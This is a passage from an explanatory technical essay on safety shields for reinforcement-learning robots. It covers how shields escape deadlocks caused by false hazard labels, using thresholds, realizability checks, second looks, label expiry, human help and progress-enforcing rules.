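The belief update also treats each picture as independent evidence, so glare that causes the same error in several pictures can make the shield too confident, much as repeated reports inflated the agent's belief at the coffee machine. Scarbro and Mangal's tests drew each output independently given the state, so they did not include errors with a shared cause.

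Schäfers and colleagues tested two ways for a planner to use the network's uncertainty about its predictions. One ignores a prediction when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the other gives uncertain predictions less weight. With many noisy images, ignoring uncertain predictions helped a simulated car at a junction, but in the flower world the planner did best when it used every prediction at full weight. Schäfers and colleagues suspect that the network's uncertainty in the flower world was usually between only a few species, so an uncertain prediction was still better than having no prediction.

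At the junction, where the car had to recognise the colour of a traffic light, the network often misclassified noisy images with high confidence. Neither method could detect these errors, which distorted the belief more than uncertain predictions would have.

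## How can a shield leave a deadlock without giving up safety?

In the lock, the shield that weighted states by probability permitted no door for 67 of every 1,000 robots. Elsewhere in the building, a robot can always stand still, so it never runs out of actions, but one false "spill" label can keep it out of the clean room indefinitely. A remedy for one of these deadlocks may not fix the other, and almost every remedy relies on some of the labels being correct.

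### Relative and absolute thresholds

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let val(a) be the probability of a violation if the agent takes action a and then acts as safely as possible, and let optval be the lowest such probability among the available actions. The shield permits a if

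δ × val(a) ≤ optval

where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, at δ = 0.5 the shield permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, because its val equals optval and multiplying by δ can't make it larger. The agent therefore always has an action.

That action may still be dangerous. Suppose that in the lock, using the wrong door and breaking the fire rule are equally bad. For the 67 stuck robots, the clean-room door carries a risk of 27%, the quarantine bay 73% and staying put 100%. With δ = 0.5, the shield sends all 67 into the clean room, including 18 that are contaminated. The detector missed the other 2 contaminated robots, so all 20 get in, as they would with no detector. Jansen and colleagues' tests with the game Pac-Man show a similar limit. With one ghost, the shield raised the share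 of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1% to 7%, because its ten-step lookahead could not keep the ghosts from encircling the player.

Risks that a shield permits one at a time can also add up to more than the safety limit. In an example from Heck and colleagues, even the safest policy fails 10% of the time, and the agent can take two gambles. Taking one raises the risk of failure to 19%, and taking both raises it to 27.1%. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits each gamble, since half of 19% is less than 10%, so an agent that takes both exceeds a 20% limit.

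A relative threshold does not resolve the deadlock at the ordinary clean-room door. After a false "spill" detection, the shield puts the risk of entering at 1 and the risk of waiting at 0, so it allows entry only if δ × 1 ≤ 0, which requires δ to be 0. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ whenever progress stalls and restoring it once the agent moves on, but this robot stays stuck until δ reaches 0, at which point the shield no longer blocks any action.

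An absolute threshold can bound the overall risk. Jansen and colleagues describe a shield that permits an action only if the risk stays at or below λ even when the agent makes the worst choices afterwards, but they note that it may leave no action at all. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, combine absolute and relative thresholds in a programming library. Their shield applies an absolute limit, such as a 5% risk over the next 15 steps, and if no action passes, it permits the least risky ones. This removes deadlocks, but the limit no longer holds when the shield uses this fallback. The library also requires a function that maps each observation to a state of the model, so a wrong label makes the shield look up the risks of the wrong state.

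Heck and colleagues get both an available action and an overall bound on risk by giving the shield a memory of the agent's path. Their shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then adds choices from the agent's records one at a time, keeping each only if the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the risk limit. In a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%, a conventional shield permitted 21% of a reward-seeking agent's choices. The shield with memory permitted 66% and kept the risk at 20%, while a relative shield with a fixed margin permitted all of them, but the risk reached 24%. The bound assumes a correct model, a known state and a starting point from which some policy meets the limit.

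### Checking every state in advance

Designers can also try to rule out stuck states before the machine runs. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield "proper" if it has a safe action for every possible sensor reading and every possible content of its memory. Logicians call a rule realizable if it allows such a shield. The designer checks whether any combination of reading and memory leaves the shield with no action that obeys the rule. If one does, the designer must change the rule.

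Testing is a poor substitute for this check. Kim and colleagues' robot steers around obstacles with a laser scanner, and one of its rules forbids repeating a recent action in the same place. In one version, the shield remembered 100 steps and distinguished 30 kinds of action. It never ran out of actions in 500 test runs, but the check found that it could. (Even with no cases in 500 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%.)

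A proof of this kind covers only the label combinations the designer allowed for. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because it could ignite the gas. The guarantee that a safe action always exists depends on the designers' assumption that high water and methane never occur together. One false methane alarm during high water breaks that assumption, and the shield is then required both to run the pump and to keep it off. In tests where the two hazards actually occurred together, a shield that had satisfied both rules throughout training failed in every evaluation.

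Georgescu and colleagues pause the agent, rewrite the assumption to fit what happened, weaken a rule if necessary and compute a new shield. The repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane, and the agent satisfied it in every evaluation. But the repair program treats the labels as true. After a single false alarm, it would stop requiring the pump to run when the detector reports methane, and the mine could then flood if false alarms were frequent.

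A designer could instead include in the model every combination that the detector might report, even those that cannot occur. A robot got stuck on the ramp before the clean-room door because the model excluded spills there. If the model includes them, the shield keeps even a clean robot off the ramp, because an alarm halfway up would leave it without a safe action. If the ramp is the only way in, the robot is then permanently deadlocked, whereas before it got stuck only rarely.

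Kim and colleagues' check covers states that a shielded robot could never reach, which they list as a limitation. This is arguably an advantage for a shield with an unreliable detector, because a false label can put the shield's copy of the automaton into one of those states.

### Looking again

A second look helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) considers a stationary robot aimed at a static scene. The detector's outputs are then so strongly correlated that a few images provide all the information available from that viewpoint, though a new viewpoint can provide more.

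In the example of 1,000 patches, the network at a threshold of 0.5 raised 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. Suppose the robot takes a second picture after every alarm and cancels the alarm if that picture looks dry. If it takes the second picture from the same spot, the same errors may recur, leaving all 49 false alarms. If it takes the picture from a new angle and the errors are independent, only 2 or 3 false alarms remain, but the robot also cancels about 2 of the 18 true alarms. If ten of the dry patches look wet from every angle, about 12 false alarms remain. Waiting before taking the second picture helps if low sun caused the false alarm, because the sun moves, but not if a glossy tile caused it.

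*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that looks again when its first view is inconclusive. Before and after each action, the robot queries a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures) to check a particular fact, such as whether a cup is on the table. It words the question in several ways and takes the majority answer. If the answers conflict, or the model classifies the view as insufficient, the robot moves in a direction suggested by the model and queries it again, up to a fixed number of times.

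The robot completed 88% of its tasks in real-world trials, compared with 76% and 69% for two other systems. Those systems differed in other ways too, so second looks may not account for the whole gap. Rewording the question is a weak test of a label, because every version concerns the same picture and glare can cause the same error in every answer. When the robot has used up its moves, the program returns the latest majority answer even if that answer is still uncertain. A cautious shield would instead treat a hazard proposition as true and a permission proposition as false, which brings back the deadlock.

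Looking again also requires time and a safe place. The lock offers neither, and a car at 30 metres a second can look only a few times before it must brake. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) addresses this shortage with a monitor that selects the most informative observations when sensing and communication are limited. Looking can also be dangerous. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) warns that a robot may approach a person or an obstacle for a better view, and that a small gain in information doesn't justify the risk.

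### Letting an old label lapse

If nothing confirms an old hazard label, the shield could let it expire. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, do something similar for hazards such as the area around a wet-floor sign. Their robot divides the floor into cells and counts how many observed points in each cell looked safe or unsafe:

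P(safe) = safe points / (safe points + unsafe points)

The robot may enter a cell if this share reaches a threshold τ. With τ = 0.9, a cell with 10 unsafe points reopens after 90 safe ones, so a sign that has been removed eventually stops blocking the corridor. The formula counts every point as separate evidence, although many may come from one misleading picture. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that if a region is hard to recognise at one moment, it is likely to be hard to recognise at the next. For their guarantee, they set aside part of the permitted risk for the worst settings and assume cautious detection rates elsewhere.

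This kind of expiry works for marks about the floor, because later pictures show the same floor, but not for the mark *contaminated*, which is about the robot's wheels. Ten minutes of driving along a dry corridor produces hundreds of "no spill" labels, which provide no evidence of whether the wheels are clean.

Suppose each of the 67 alarms in the example happens on a separate trip to the clean room, and the mark lapses on a timer before the robot reaches the door. The timer prevents 49 needless detours to the washing bay, but it lets the robot in with contaminated wheels 18 times, so 27% of the lapsed marks lead to a violation. A longer timer reduces this risk only if the dirt wears off. If half of the contaminated wheels come clean every ten minutes, the risk falls from 27% to 5% after about 24 minutes.

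It is much safer to require evidence about the wheels themselves. Suppose a camera in the corridor photographs them, with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the mark lapses only if every picture looks clean:

| Clean pictures required | Detours avoided (of 49) | Contaminated robots admitted (of 18), independent misses | The same, if 1% of dirty wheels look clean in every picture |
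|---|---|---|---|
| none (timer only) | 49 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 47 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 42 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

With two pictures, the added risk is about 0.4% per lapsed mark if the misses are independent and 0.7% with the shared cause. A third picture cuts the risk tenfold in the first case but by less than half in the second. This risk is in addition to the violations from the 2 spills that the floor camera missed, which never produced a mark.

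### Stopping, retreating or asking a person

When another look is unlikely to change the decision, *Active Visual Perception* recommends stopping, retreating or asking a person for help. Stopping is the simplest fallback, and Ravichandran and colleagues rely on it to ensure that their controller always has a permitted command. They also assume that no update marks the robot's current position as unsafe, so the robot must recognise each hazard before driving into it. Kim and colleagues point out that a default safe action is not always available in a changing environment.

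Retreating can do more than stopping because it can put the robot in a known state. For example, going to the washing bay is safe whether or not the wheels are dirty, and a successful wash makes the state *clean* in both the world and the shield's copy. This requires one detour and a reliable "washed" sensor. In the lock, a third door back to the corridor would serve the same purpose and might be cheaper than a better detector. Where no such place exists, a machine can learn how to retreat. *RECREG* takes replacement actions from a backup policy trained to maximise the probability of staying safe. If the training labels were wrong, however, the policy may have learned to retreat from the wrong things. In the main tests of *RESCUE*, scripted retreats for robot arms used fewer resources than full resets but brought no clear gain.

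A person can supply information that the detector lacks, if there is time. Suppose one person can answer 30 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random times and vary in difficulty, a standard queueing formula gives the average time until a robot has its answer as 1/(30 − requests per hour), in hours:

| Requests per hour | Average time until the answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 6 minutes |
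| 28 | 30 minutes |
| 30 or more | grows without limit |

Increasing the requests from 20 to 28 an hour makes the delay five times as long. If 73% of the 28 requests are false alarms, as in the example above, halving the false alarms cuts the average delay from 30 minutes to about 5. The formula assumes that the robots send requests independently, so it understates the delay when a shared cause makes many of them send requests at once, as Waymo's taxis did during the San Francisco power cut.

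### Shields that require progress

These remedies all respond to a deadlock after it begins or try to keep some action available, but a shield can also enforce progress directly. Kim and colleagues' rule against repeating recent actions is a simple example. They tested it on a robot whose policy did not receive the laser readings. Without a shield, the robot reached its goal in 22% of runs and collided in 78%. A shield against collisions raised success to 40% and eliminated the collisions, but most of the remaining runs timed out as the robot moved back and forth. Adding the rule against repetition raised success to 47%, and choosing the safe action closest to the policy's own raised it to 69%. Collisions returned in about 1% of runs because obstacles could fit between the laser beams, and even a proven shield could not avoid obstacles that its sensor did not detect.

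Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, go further with a shield for omega-regular rules, a broad class of rules about endless runs that covers both safety and liveness. Their shield adjusts the probabilities with which the agent's policy chooses its actions. Unsafe actions get probability zero. For an action that the agent must take again and again, the shield counts how often the agent has passed up the opportunity and adds

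γ × count

to the action's probability. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Actions whose probability falls to a small cut-off or below drop out, so the agent eventually has to take the required one.

Suppose a robot must visit the washing bay regularly, but its policy turns towards the bay only 5% of the time. With γ = 0.1, the probability of turning rises to 37% after 5 missed opportunities and 68% after 20. With a cut-off of 10%, the shield forces the turn after 85 missed opportunities, or after 9 if γ = 1. Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 383 random grids, where a robot collected rewards and had to keep returning to a target area. A higher γ made the visits more frequent but lowered the average reward, especially when the target was far from the rewards.

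Georgescu and colleagues' shield is less forceful. It blocks actions that would make the goal unreachable, but it doesn't push the agent towards the goal. For the mine, they added the requirement that high water must always clear eventually. No shield could guarantee this if methane might stay forever, so they had to assume that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row, again and again. If a detector never stops reporting methane, this assumption fails even if the air is clean. Letting the methane label lapse would satisfy the assumption in the shield's records, but the pump might then start while methane is still present.

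Anand and colleagues assume that the shield is given the possible transitions between states, and that each proposition corresponds to a fixed set of states, so they take the labels to be correct. If the camera reports a spill every time the delivery robot crosses the glossy tile, their shield can keep sending the robot back to the washing bay, but the robot cannot complete a delivery. A missed spill is worse, because a shield that also enforces deliveries raises the probability of entering the clean room each time the contaminated robot could enter but doesn't, until it goes in. An ordinary safety shield would only permit the robot to enter, and the robot might still go elsewhere.
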